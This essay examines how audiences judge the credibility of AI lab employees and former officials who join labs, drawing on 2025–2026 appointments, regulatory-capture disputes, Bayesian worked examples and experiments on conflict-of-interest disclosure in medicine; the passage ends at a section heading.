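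On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that there was now a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI "in the very near term", and he didn't think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought this could take several months to several years, and that AI systems which improve their successors could then advance too fast for anyone to control. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce the danger if it responded well.

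He also wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and that people should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This was an unusual request from a new director. Companies appoint respected critics partly to reassure people, and Christiano was asking readers not to be reassured by his appointment. He can't fully control how people react to it, though. OpenAI was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and having a well-known safety researcher on its safety committee was good news for the company whatever he wrote.

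Press reports gave both favorable and skeptical views of the appointment. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) led with the new board member's warning and set his appointment beside the incidents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, a day earlier. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in disaster, but here it also implied that OpenAI had not picked a yes-man. TuttoTech presented him as a new watchman for safety. Financial News wrote that the appointment could strengthen safety but had also fed suspicions that AI companies recruit from government to influence regulation.

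Reactions from named safety researchers are harder to find. They would be useful because these researchers know his work best and would notice if he softened it. Without their reactions, the mild reception shows mainly that journalists and politicians weren't alarmed.

He had earlier moved in the other direction, leaving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, on which Cuéllar later sat, when he entered government in 2024. In 2026, by contrast, he kept a public position when he joined OpenAI's board. Leaving the trust ended his formal tie to Anthropic but didn't erase his personal history with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two had shared a home in the mid-2010s, when they were colleagues at OpenAI. METR, an evaluation group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, had also published an independent report on OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack only weeks before he joined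 the board. Skeptics could have pointed to his ties to OpenAI, to its main rival or to its investigators.

### Officials who had already left office

As British prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit in 2023 and launched the UK's AI Safety Institute. In 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. That October, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs until its abolition, published its reasoning for clearing the job.

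The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) distinguishes two suspicions about Sunak's job at Anthropic that critics often conflate. The committee rejected the first, that the job was a reward for something he did in office, because he had met Anthropic only in a group and had never made a decision specific to the company. The second was that he could give Anthropic inside information or unfair access to government. His information was less current after 14 months out of office, but the committee thought the worry about access reasonable. It wrote that if he initiated any contact with the government for Anthropic, it would be impossible to mitigate the risk of "perceived lobbying".

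It therefore barred him from lobbying or contacting the government on Anthropic's behalf, and from advising on the company's bids for public contracts. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics, a role he described as a sort of internal think tank. The limits ended in July 2026, two years after his last day as a minister. Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

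In September 2026 Darling nevertheless listed Sunak as part of Anthropic's "arsenal" in British politics, and Financial News named him among the recruits who had raised concern. Neither article mentioned the conditions or the donated pay. Two articles are weak evidence, and Darling was unlikely to be reassured by a committee. But the conditions were meant to reassure people about Sunak, and they can only reassure people who know about them.

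Chris Liddell, a former Trump official, had been out of government for five years when he joined Anthropic's board, and had also been an executive at Microsoft and General Motors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said he had a record of getting governance right "when the stakes are highest", the Washington Examiner reported. The newspaper noted that Anthropic already used both Republican- and Democrat-backed lobbying firms, and that the appointment followed its public quarrel with the White House the previous autumn. The appointment weakened one reason for distrusting the company, its hiring of Democrats.

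Cuéllar's appointment as Anthropic's head of global affairs became public in early August 2026. The San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) prominently featured his own statement about the stakes. Anthropic described him as a current professor at Stanford Law School and a senior fellow at the university's institute for human-centred AI, and did not say whether he would give up either post. These posts carry no power over public money or regulation, but they give him an academic title to speak under, and an audience may listen to a Stanford professor when it wouldn't listen to a company's chief lobbyist.

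The appointment could have been more controversial. Anyone who thought the company was writing its own rules could have pointed to his work on the study behind SB 53, the California AI law that Anthropic endorsed.

### The charge that Anthropic captures its regulators

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, that warned of unpredictable AI systems. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

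Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He preferred a single federal standard, with simple rules and thresholds that spared start-ups. He compared the transparency he wanted to labels on food and medicine.

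Regulatory capture in Sacks's sense would need rules that burden Anthropic's smaller competitors more than Anthropic, but SB 53 applies to developers with high revenue. Sacks had a better point when he argued that many state laws together would become a "patchwork", since a company with a large legal team can cope with fifty sets of rules more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic had opposed a federal bill that would have blocked state AI laws for a decade, but this doesn't show that it wanted the rules because they would hurt other companies. Clark also said he preferred a single standard, which would remove the patchwork.

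Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman acknowledged that his firm, Greylock, had invested in the company, which makes his praise weak evidence of its character. Sacks responded by calling Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and argued that the AI safety lobby was allied with the left and angry about its lost influence. Dario Amodei replied in a statement that he and the administration had the same goals, and quoted Vice President Vance in support.

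Trump officials also objected to Anthropic hiring several former Biden staff that year. This complaint was separate from the October quarrel, which was about laws and warnings, but the two are easy to conflate because people who had helped write Biden's AI policy now worked for a company that wanted more of it. The charge of capture would apply to the hires only if they had served Anthropic while in government or were now using their connections to get rules that serve it. Agreeing with a company before joining it is what one would expect if people tend to join companies whose views they share.

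### The Matheny documents

The closest thing to evidence of the first kind is the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), which drew on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records concern Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and he brought in Ben Buchanan, one of its senior staff, to help write AI policy.

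Buchanan joined the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and think tanks lend specialists to the government. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In the White House, Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

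Senator Ted Cruz made the broader accusation in 2024, when he wrote to federal agencies that such fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from inside to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda", and he named Moskovitz.

The case that Anthropic influenced the chip rules has several weaknesses. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have started in order to help the company. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's White House salary, though he still had a post at a centre that depended on the foundation. Anthropic's letter supporting export controls came after the policy, and a firm worried about Chinese competition would welcome such rules whoever wrote them. The Washington Examiner conceded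 that the ties didn't show donors dictating anyone's views, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them. It added that, according to some, this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates.

Buchanan said that he had followed all legal and ethics rules, had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and had worked his whole career to keep America ahead of China in AI. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper also asked Matheny, who now runs the research organisation RAND, for comment, but printed no reply from him.

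In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stood to profit himself, but his charity did, and a critic of its grants to AI policy groups would have at least as much reason to object to that.

### Person, company, politics or public role

The reaction to Clifford was fast because he had kept a public role. Onwurah could demand an answer from a minister responsible for ARIA. Sunak, Liddell and Cuéllar had no government post left to resign, so their critics could only complain.

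Keeping a public role doesn't explain why Clifford and Christiano were received differently, since both did so. The differences between their jobs probably matter. Clifford headed an agency that hands out hundreds of millions of pounds and was going to Anthropic to deal with governments, while Christiano advised an office and was going to OpenAI to supervise the company. An official who joins a lab's oversight body can say he is continuing the same work, which a lobbyist can't. Clifford's critics also worried about British start-ups that might be outbid or bought, whereas no such group had an obvious grievance against Christiano.

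The person seems to matter as well. Christiano had been giving public warnings for years and opened with another one about his new employer. The warning alone can't explain his mild reception, since Clark had also warned about AI from inside a lab and Sacks called it fearmongering. One difference is that Clark had co-founded a company that was asking for regulation, while Christiano was asking people to judge the company by its results. Another is that Sacks had already made up his mind about Anthropic's motives.

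Which company an official joined made less difference than one might expect. Anthropic attracted the loudest complaints from the Trump White House, but Sacks used the same phrase, "regulatory capture", when he questioned Ball, a former Trump administration colleague who had joined OpenAI. Darling didn't distinguish between the two labs. The Revolving Door Project, on the left, has concentrated on officials from a Democratic administration, so partisan loyalty doesn't explain its choice of targets. Politics still seems to affect which conflicts people look for. Cruz examined Biden's fellows and their funders, and Darling examined an American company's influence over British ministers. Both found real ties, but each would probably have been less interested in the other's.

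These cases also drew unusual attention. Most of the hundred or so former Biden officials at AI companies took their jobs without prompting a parliamentary letter or a newspaper investigation, so comparing famous cases can't show how colleagues, reporters or ministers privately treated the rest.

Those who welcomed the moves had two main arguments. The first, which recruits such as Christiano and Cuéllar also make, is that they can do some good from inside. Financial News granted that hiring Christiano might improve safety. The second is about national advantage, and Clifford's supporters in the technology industry made it lightly. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, a British trade body, joked on X that Clifford was helping Anthropic stay "the most British-coded major lab" and called the news exciting. His members are among the companies that Darling thought would suffer. Darling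 suspected that some in the industry congratulated Clifford because, at the time, he still expected to chair a public body that funds British technology.

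## Why do audiences discount what a lab employee says?

A reader who distrusts a lab employee may think she is lying for pay, or only that she is biased. Calling her a "shill" implies that she is lying, because a shill promotes a company's interests while posing as neutral. The word fits badly when everyone knows who the speaker works for, as they did with Dean Ball and Matt Clifford. Much of the distrust in their cases makes more sense as suspicion of bias.

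Psychologists distinguish two kinds of suspicion that audiences can have about a speaker. Knowledge bias is the suspicion that her position has distorted what she believes, and reporting bias is the suspicion that she isn't saying what she believes. Calling an employee a shill is an extreme accusation of reporting bias, but an employee can show this bias without lying, for instance by leaving out an awkward fact because her manager would mind.

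Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested both suspicions in a 1978 experiment, which Wood summarised in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Students read about a small town whose main employer could either change its waste disposal quickly, at some risk to its finances, or gradually, at the risk of ruining a river. The researchers wrote the story so that readers would start out neutral. The students then read part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side.

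Some students learned that the lawyer had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. When his background matched his speech, students thought he was sincere but found him less persuasive than the lawyer from industry who took the same position. When he spoke to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism, students thought he was telling the crowd what it wanted to hear, and they found him insincere and unpersuasive.

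People who believe that a lab employee means what she says may still suspect that her job has shaped her views. Ball's promise that nobody at OpenAI would edit his newsletter addressed reporting bias, but it didn't reassure readers who thought that working there would change how he saw things.

Wood explained the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, when people see another reason for a statement, such as the speaker's job, they are less likely to think he said it because it's true. Under the augmentation principle, people give a statement more weight if the speaker had a reason not to make it. She also expected people with little at stake in a topic to judge a message by easy cues, such as the speaker's background, instead of studying the arguments. Most people who read a post about an AI bill probably have little at stake in it.

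### How a job can bias a speaker

Salary and promotion mostly give an employee a reason to watch what she says, since her manager influences both and can read her posts. Equity is different because its value depends on the company's, which a single article is unlikely to change much. Suppose a policy specialist holds shares worth $2 million, and a proposed law would cut the company's value by 5%, costing her $100,000. If her article has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the law passes, her expected gain from writing a dishonest one is $10.

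Suppose a law would reduce the value of an employee's shares by $100,000, but her testimony is so unlikely to decide whether it passes that lying would gain her only about $10 on average. She would not risk her reputation for $10, but the possible loss still gives her a reason to hope the law is a bad idea, and that hope may affect how she reads every study about it. Equity is therefore more likely to distort what ordinary staff believe than to make them lie. A chief executive has a stronger incentive to lie because he or she owns far more shares and might actually decide the law by testifying.

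Equity can also affect how a company's staff act as a group. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from profit-seeking shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", its term for everyone else with a stake in future profits, including the companies' own staff. Its main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, the board rehired him within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left.

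The episode is ambiguous evidence of how much money influenced the staff. They may have signed the threat to protect their shares, but also because they liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. It is better evidence that lab staff can act as a bloc, which matters when counting how many of them agree on something.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that a small shareholder may sell to a buyer he expects to do harm because his one vote makes almost no difference and he doesn't feel responsible. A lab employee could reason the same way when she decides not to raise an objection.

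Loyalty to colleagues can bias what a lab employee believes and what she says. If she criticises the lab's safety record, she criticises people she has lunch with. She also hears her colleagues' account of every dispute in detail, but hears outside critics' account second-hand.

Lab employees have access to confidential information that makes them better informed, but audiences find them harder to believe because they can't share it. An employee may have seen test results that justify her claim, but an outsider can't tell whether she has such evidence or is repeating what her colleagues say.

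A policy specialist at a lab who may later want to work at another lab or in government has reasons to avoid making enemies in either. Scholars who have never worked at a lab may hope to, so outsiders are not necessarily disinterested.

The selection effect is a separate reason for doubt. If a lab hires its policy staff from among experts who already share its views, their agreement is weak evidence that those views are right. A lab with the opposite views could probably have found experts who agreed with it too.

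### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much discounting is reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed law on AI testing would do more harm than good, which is a claim that would suit a lab. He then hears someone assert it. What he should believe depends on how often that person would assert such a claim if it were true and how often if it were false:

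belief after hearing = (prior × rate if true) ÷ (prior × rate if true + (1 − prior) × rate if false)

If 100 of 200 claims of this sort are true, and an outsider asserts 90 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones, a listener hears 110 claims from her. Since 90 of those are true, he should be 82% confident in each. If an employee also asserts 90 of the true claims but 60 of the false ones, he hears 150 claims and should be 60% confident in each.

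Now suppose the claim criticizes the employee's own lab. She is reluctant to make it and would voice only 30 of 100 true criticisms, but she would almost never invent one and would voice only 3 of 100 false ones. Of the 33 criticisms the listener hears, 30 are true, so he should be 91% confident that any one of them is true. Such a criticism is a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker or her employer if people believed it.

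| Speaker and claim | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Listener moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, claim that suits the lab | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Employee, claim that suits the lab | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Employee, criticism of the lab | 30% | 3% | 91% |

The rates in this example are invented. The employee loses credibility only because of the 60 false claims, and the listener's arithmetic is the same whether she is lying or believes them. The difference matters when he looks for a way to check. A leaked private message in which she makes the same claim to a friend would remove most of his worry about reporting bias but none of his worry about knowledge bias.

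An employee's silence about a criticism is weak evidence that the criticism is false. Of the 167 criticisms she doesn't voice, 70 are true and 97 are false, so her silence should lower a listener's estimate that a given criticism is true from 50% to 42%. Readers who take her silence as proof that all is well at the lab are overrating it, and those who take it as a sign of guilt are updating slightly in the wrong direction.

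If four such employees reached their views independently and all asserted the claim, they would raise the listener's confidence in it to 84%, slightly higher than one outsider would. But colleagues read the same internal documents and often share an equity plan, so the fourth employee's statement probably adds much less than the first's.

### When the listener gets the rates wrong

The listener has to guess how often the employee would assert true and false claims, and a wrong guess can lead him to ignore good advice. Suppose she is as careful as the outsider and would assert only 20 of the false claims, but he assumes she would assert 60. He then thinks her claims are 60% likely to be correct, when the right figure is 82%. If he is a minister who acts only on advice he thinks is at least 75% likely to be correct, he ignores everything she tells him, including 90 true claims.

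A listener can also trust an expert too much. If he treats her as an outsider when she would assert 60 of the false claims, he gives each of the 150 claims he hears an 82% chance of being true. He therefore expects about 27 to be false, but 60 are.

A more cynical listener may assume that the employee would say the same thing whether or not it was true. He then stays 50% confident in the claim and learns nothing from her. Some people even treat a lab employee's support for a claim as a reason to think it false. That would make sense only if she asserted false claims more often than true ones, and it's hard to see why anyone would, even for pay.

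A listener can judge lab staff correctly on average and still misjudge each of them. Suppose he thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that all employees would assert 90 of every 100 true claims. Half of them are careful and would also assert 30 of every 100 false claims, while the other half are loyalists and would assert 90. Hearing a careful employee make the claim should raise his confidence in it to 75%, and hearing a loyalist should leave it at 50%. If he can't tell them apart, his confidence will be 60% in either case, and he will trust the careful employee less than he should because of her colleagues' habits. She can distinguish herself by criticising the lab when it deserves it, or by having a record from before she joined.

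Work that an expert published before joining a lab deserves more weight than it usually gets. If a scholar's article left a reader 82% confident in its conclusion before any lab was paying her, he has no reason to drop to 60% when she takes a job at one, unless he suspects that she was already hoping for the job when she wrote it. The same reasoning applies to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's earlier study on California AI law.

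### Judging the argument itself

All of this applies when the listener relies on the speaker's word. If an OpenAI employee argues that a bill would cover university researchers because it applies to every model above a certain size, the listener can read the bill and check how large university models are. Rejecting the argument because of who employs her is an ad hominem fallacy, since her employer doesn't affect whether the premises are true or the conclusion follows from them.

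It is hard to judge policy arguments separately from the person making them, because many contain a premise that the listener can't check. A lab employee's statement that "our internal tests found no danger" is testimony, even when it is part of a good argument. An advocate can also give five sound arguments against a bill and leave out six sound arguments for it. The listener has no grounds to reject any of the five, but has reason to suspect there are others and look for them.

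A post by the Cornell professor Yoav Artzi shows both the use and the limits of considering motives. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, published during the July 2026 dispute over Chinese models, Artzi (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic opposed open models because those models threatened the companies' valuations. He said that academics cheered for open models because their research depends on them, "including mine!" He also wrote that the security arguments against open models were "not invalid".

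Every side had an interest, so motives couldn't settle the dispute. Artzi spent the rest of the post on two questions that readers can consider without knowing who pays him. He asked who would fund the training of open models, which costs far more in hardware and energy than developing ordinary open-source software. He also asked how large a role Chinese industrial policy plays in the free models.

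Artzi disclosed that he works at Google DeepMind, and said he was writing only as a professor and would not discuss Google. Readers should judge his points about OpenAI and Anthropic on their merits, while remembering that both companies are Google's rivals. The main reason to discount the post is that it leaves out Google's own interest in the question.

### Are a lab's warnings marketing?

Lab staff often warn that AI could be very dangerous. The worked example suggests that such warnings deserve extra trust, but a common objection is that they are marketing. A product that could threaten civilisation must be powerful, so the warning may attract customers and investors. It may also encourage rules that hurt small rivals, as David Sacks alleged of Anthropic. On this view the employee isn't speaking against her interest, and the 91% is a mistake.

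If the reply is right that staff gain something from sounding the alarm, they will raise more false alarms. Suppose they voice 15 of 100 false warnings instead of 3, and still voice 30 of the 100 true ones. The listener should then put the chance that a warning is true at 67%. If they would voice 30 of each, his estimate should stay at 50%. It shouldn't fall below that, because a marketing motive can at most make a warning worthless as evidence, which leaves the danger as likely as it seemed before.

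If warnings about AI help sell a lab's products, an employee who plays down the danger is speaking against her employer's interest and has earned some extra trust. Critics can still dismiss the lab's warnings as marketing and its reassurances as self-serving, up to a point, because a lab might want investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are safe. To make that case, they have to look at who the audience was for each statement.

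Audiences also have more reason to discount some warnings than others. The claim that "AI will soon be able to do almost anything" makes the company's product sound impressive, while a statement that the company's own precautions are inadequate is harder to use in marketing. Paul Christiano gave the second kind of warning when he joined OpenAI's board. Appointing him may make the company look open-minded, but a desire to help its sales is a poor explanation for a belief he already held.

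The claim that an employee's warning is just marketing is strongest when the warning doesn't require her or the company to give anything up. Marketing becomes a less convincing explanation if she also asks the company to delay a release or accept an outside inspection.

### Experiments on speaking against one's interest

Psychologists have studied statements against interest since at least 1966, when Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published one of the earliest experiments. *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the research, which consistently found that people trusted a speaker more, and thought his message more valid, when he argued against his own interest.

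Petty and his colleagues noticed that every speaker in these experiments had gone against his personal interest. They thought people might react differently to someone who went against his group's interest. They gave 66 white students at Ohio State University the opening of a letter about who should receive a scholarship. The writer, "Bill Johnston", was Black, and his parents hadn't attended his university. In some versions he argued either that he deserved the scholarship or that another finalist did. In others he argued that it should go to minority students, or to the children of alumni.

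Students trusted Johnston more when he gave up his own claim to the money. When he argued against his own group, they were surprised but didn't trust him more. The researchers proposed that someone who goes against his group may look fair-minded or disloyal, and that the two impressions cancel out. In a second experiment, the surprise made people examine the arguments more closely.

A lab employee who criticises her company may lose pay or promotion, which should earn her trust, but she also turns on her colleagues, which may not. The experiment can't show which would influence readers more. If they think of her mainly as a member of the company, the 91% in the worked example is too high as a prediction of how they will react, even if it's right as a guide to how they should.

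A lab employee with a good argument may gain more from being read closely than from being trusted. In 1995, Joseph Priester and Richard Petty found that people, especially those who don't much enjoy thinking hard, examined a speaker's arguments less carefully when he argued against his own interest. They seem to have assumed that he must be right. So when an employee makes a weak criticism of her lab, readers may miss faults they would have spotted in a press release.

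Audiences may penalize speakers for a conflict of interest less than they reward them for speaking against their interest. Wood described a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the expected position was slightly less credible than a control speaker about whom the audience had no expectations, but just as persuasive. This is only one experiment, and Wood thought that researchers in some studies of this kind may have failed to create the expectations they wanted.

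She also expected the bonus to have a limit. A listener who strongly disagrees with a claim may doubt that the speaker made it because it's true and look for another motive, even when the claim goes against the speaker's interest. Her thesis set out to test that prediction on students' opinions about pornography on campus. The exchange between Sacks and Anthropic's Jack Clark looks like an example, because Sacks took Clark's warning about AI as a business strategy.

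Listeners may also try to correct for the direction of a source's bias. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments in which people estimated the value of used cars from the opinions of sources who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral, and who knew more or less about cars. Expertise increased a source's effect on the estimates. A lab's policy specialist resembles a car expert who is friends with the seller, so listeners have reason to value her opinion and also to correct for her bias.

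Correcting for a speaker's bias is harder in AI policy, because the direction of the bias isn't always clear. A used-car seller wants a high price, but OpenAI had reasons both to want a ban on Chinese models and to fear one, so it was hard to know which way to correct Ball's comments about those models.

### Doctors and drug companies

The largest experiments on sources with conflicts of interest come from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues recruited 269 of the 503 American internal medicine specialists they approached. Each doctor read summaries of three invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary mentioned no funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or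 a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they rated company-funded trials lower whatever their quality. Compared with no mention of a funder, industry funding had odds ratios of 0.63 for rating a trial as rigorous, 0.71 for confidence in its results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe the drug. An odds ratio below 1 means that a favourable answer became less likely. For example, an odds ratio of 0.71 would lower a doctor's chance of expressing confidence from 50% without the disclosure to about 42% with it.

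The researchers were uneasy about this discount because they thought a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012). "Believe the data", an editorial in the same issue of the New England Journal of Medicine, also regretted the discount. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, was more sympathetic, noting that past events had given doctors reason to be sceptical. It suggested companies could earn more trust by sharing their data and methods more systematically.

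The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives the best case for doctors' scepticism of company-funded research. A reader can see that a trial was large and randomised but can't see whether the company withheld data, hid an earlier failed trial, or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company-funded research, it's rational to trust it less even when the visible methods are good. But the post also says that nobody knows how large the discount should be, and that a few scandals don't prove that publicly funded research is much cleaner.

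An outsider reading a lab's report can check the reasoning and the published numbers, but not which tests the company ran and didn't mention. The study on doctors had nine authors, three of whom had taken money from drug companies or their trade association. The post's writer mentioned this "for irony's sake" but didn't think it made the study less credible. The study's design was public for anyone to criticise.

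Later experiments found little or no discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real trials, all funded by drug companies and favourable to the drug. Each of 354 French general practitioners received one summary, which either gave no financial information, named the funder, or named the funder and disclosed the authors' conflicts of interest. In 58 of the 75 trials, some authors were employees of the company, which makes this the closest medical parallel to a lab's own staff.

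On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' average confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named only the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts of interest. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the second difference ran from a 1.3-point fall to a 0.4-point rise, so a moderate loss of trust is possible.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with 395 Dutch psychiatrists and an invented antipsychotic called vinquerine. Each psychiatrist read one of four versions of a trial summary, in which the drug did well or badly and a company had or hadn't paid for the trial. The average credibility score was 4.64 out of 10 with company funding and 4.76 without, a difference that could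 easily be due to chance.

The psychiatrists did find bad news more believable, rating the credibility of trials with a disappointing result at 5.10, against 4.29 for trials in which the drug did well. But they gave no extra credit when a company had funded a trial that made its own drug look bad. Such a trial is a statement against interest, so by the logic of the worked example it should have been the most credible of the four kinds of trial.

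The three experiments conflict less than they seem to. A standard conversion turns the American odds ratios into a drop of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The French researchers designed their trial to detect a drop of 0.5, so they would probably have missed an effect of the American size. The Dutch experiment was a little larger, but its margin of error is also consistent with a small discount.

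The doctors also differed in what they knew about the experiment. Those in the American study knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were interested in funding disclosures, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) pointed out. The French and Dutch doctors didn't know the purpose and saw only one summary, so they may not have noticed the line about funding. People may discount a source with a conflict of interest mostly when something draws their attention to the conflict.

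If so, audiences will react very differently to different lab employees. Sacks and others publicly linked Ball's comments to his employer within days, so his readers were in much the same position as the American doctors. A less famous employee whose job appears in small print under an article may lose hardly any trust.

Deception seems to do more damage than money alone. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility of biomedical research* describes an experiment in which 50 hospital clinicians read about an antidepressant study. Some learned that the presenter had financial ties to the drug company, was one of its "key opinion leaders" (influential doctors paid to promote a company's products), and had put his name to a paper someone else wrote. These clinicians found the study far less credible than the others did, by 1.4 standard deviations.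 The sample was small, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of ghostwriting from the effect of the money.

Those clinicians also didn't distinguish the presenter's honesty from the truth of his data, although nothing in the story suggested that the data were wrong. Eagly's students had judged a speaker's sincerity separately from his accuracy when the only problem was his background. Once people catch a speaker hiding something, they may doubt everything else he tells them, including the parts they could check.

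Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on AI policy, in which everyone reads the same article but the author's stated employer varies between a lab, a university and a government. Surveys of trust in AI companies are a poor substitute, because general distrust may not affect how people judge a particular piece of work. The Dutch psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence study results at 8.0 out of 10 on average, but those who agreed most strongly judged the company-funded trial no more harshly than the others did.

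## Do people's views change after they join a lab?

A listener who suspects a lab employee of knowledge bias thinks that her job has changed what she believes. A researcher could test this by asking people for their views in confidence before they applied to a lab, asking them again a few years after they joined, and putting the same questions to similar people who did not join. Nobody appears to have published such a study of frontier lab staff. The available evidence comes from one-off surveys, publication records, a few individuals' written accounts of their views, and experiments on students and debaters with no connection to AI.

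To tell whether joining a lab changes people's views, we need to compare employees with similar people who stayed outside, because AI itself has changed and many people's opinions have moved with it. Suppose 100 new lab employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% on average before they joined and at 8% three years later, while the average among 100 similar people at universities fell from 11% to 9%. Something that affected both groups, such as better safety techniques, would probably explain two of the four percentage points. A reader who saw only the employees' answers might attribute the whole drop to the job.

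Working at a lab can change experts' opinions in several ways. They may learn something outsiders don't know, for instance that models behave better or worse in private tests than expected. They may talk themselves into the company's position by defending it, which psychologists call self-persuasion. They may also give in to social pressure because disagreeing with colleagues every day is tiring. Of these, only new information would make their later opinions a better guide than their earlier ones.

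### How someone could run the study

The easiest place to start would be an existing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same experts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, presented in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this makes it possible to track how individuals update their beliefs. Some members are bound to change jobs, and the institute could compare their forecasts before and after with those of members who didn't. Probably only a handful would join a frontier lab in any year, though, and a forecast of what AI will do by 2030 is quite different from an opinion about a safety bill.

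Economists have already found something close to a lottery for company jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes every submission along with the referees' reports. Acceptance of borderline papers depends a good deal on luck. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, the economists compared those whose papers were accepted with similar people whose papers had similar scores but weren't accepted. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

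Someone could now ask all these authors what they think about AI risk. By luck, slightly more of the accepted authors than the rejected ones joined companies, so a difference of opinion between the two groups would be some evidence that company jobs change minds. But the difference would be very hard to detect. If a job lowered a person's estimate of the risk by 4 points, and acceptance led an extra 5% of authors to take such jobs, the average estimates would differ by only 0.2 points. Acceptance might also change authors' opinions directly, by making them more confident in their field. The comparison would miss anyone who went to OpenAI or Anthropic, because the study's top firms were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM.

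A smaller, unplanned test is already under way. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. They came from Stanford and the universities of Chicago and Virginia, and their research at the companies is meant for decision-makers in government and business. Some observers worry that corporate backing will distort it. The professors and their former colleagues have long publication records, so anyone can compare the professors' future work with their own earlier papers and with their colleagues' work. Three people are too few to support a general conclusion, and papers show only what their authors are willing to publish.

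### Surveys that split experts by employer

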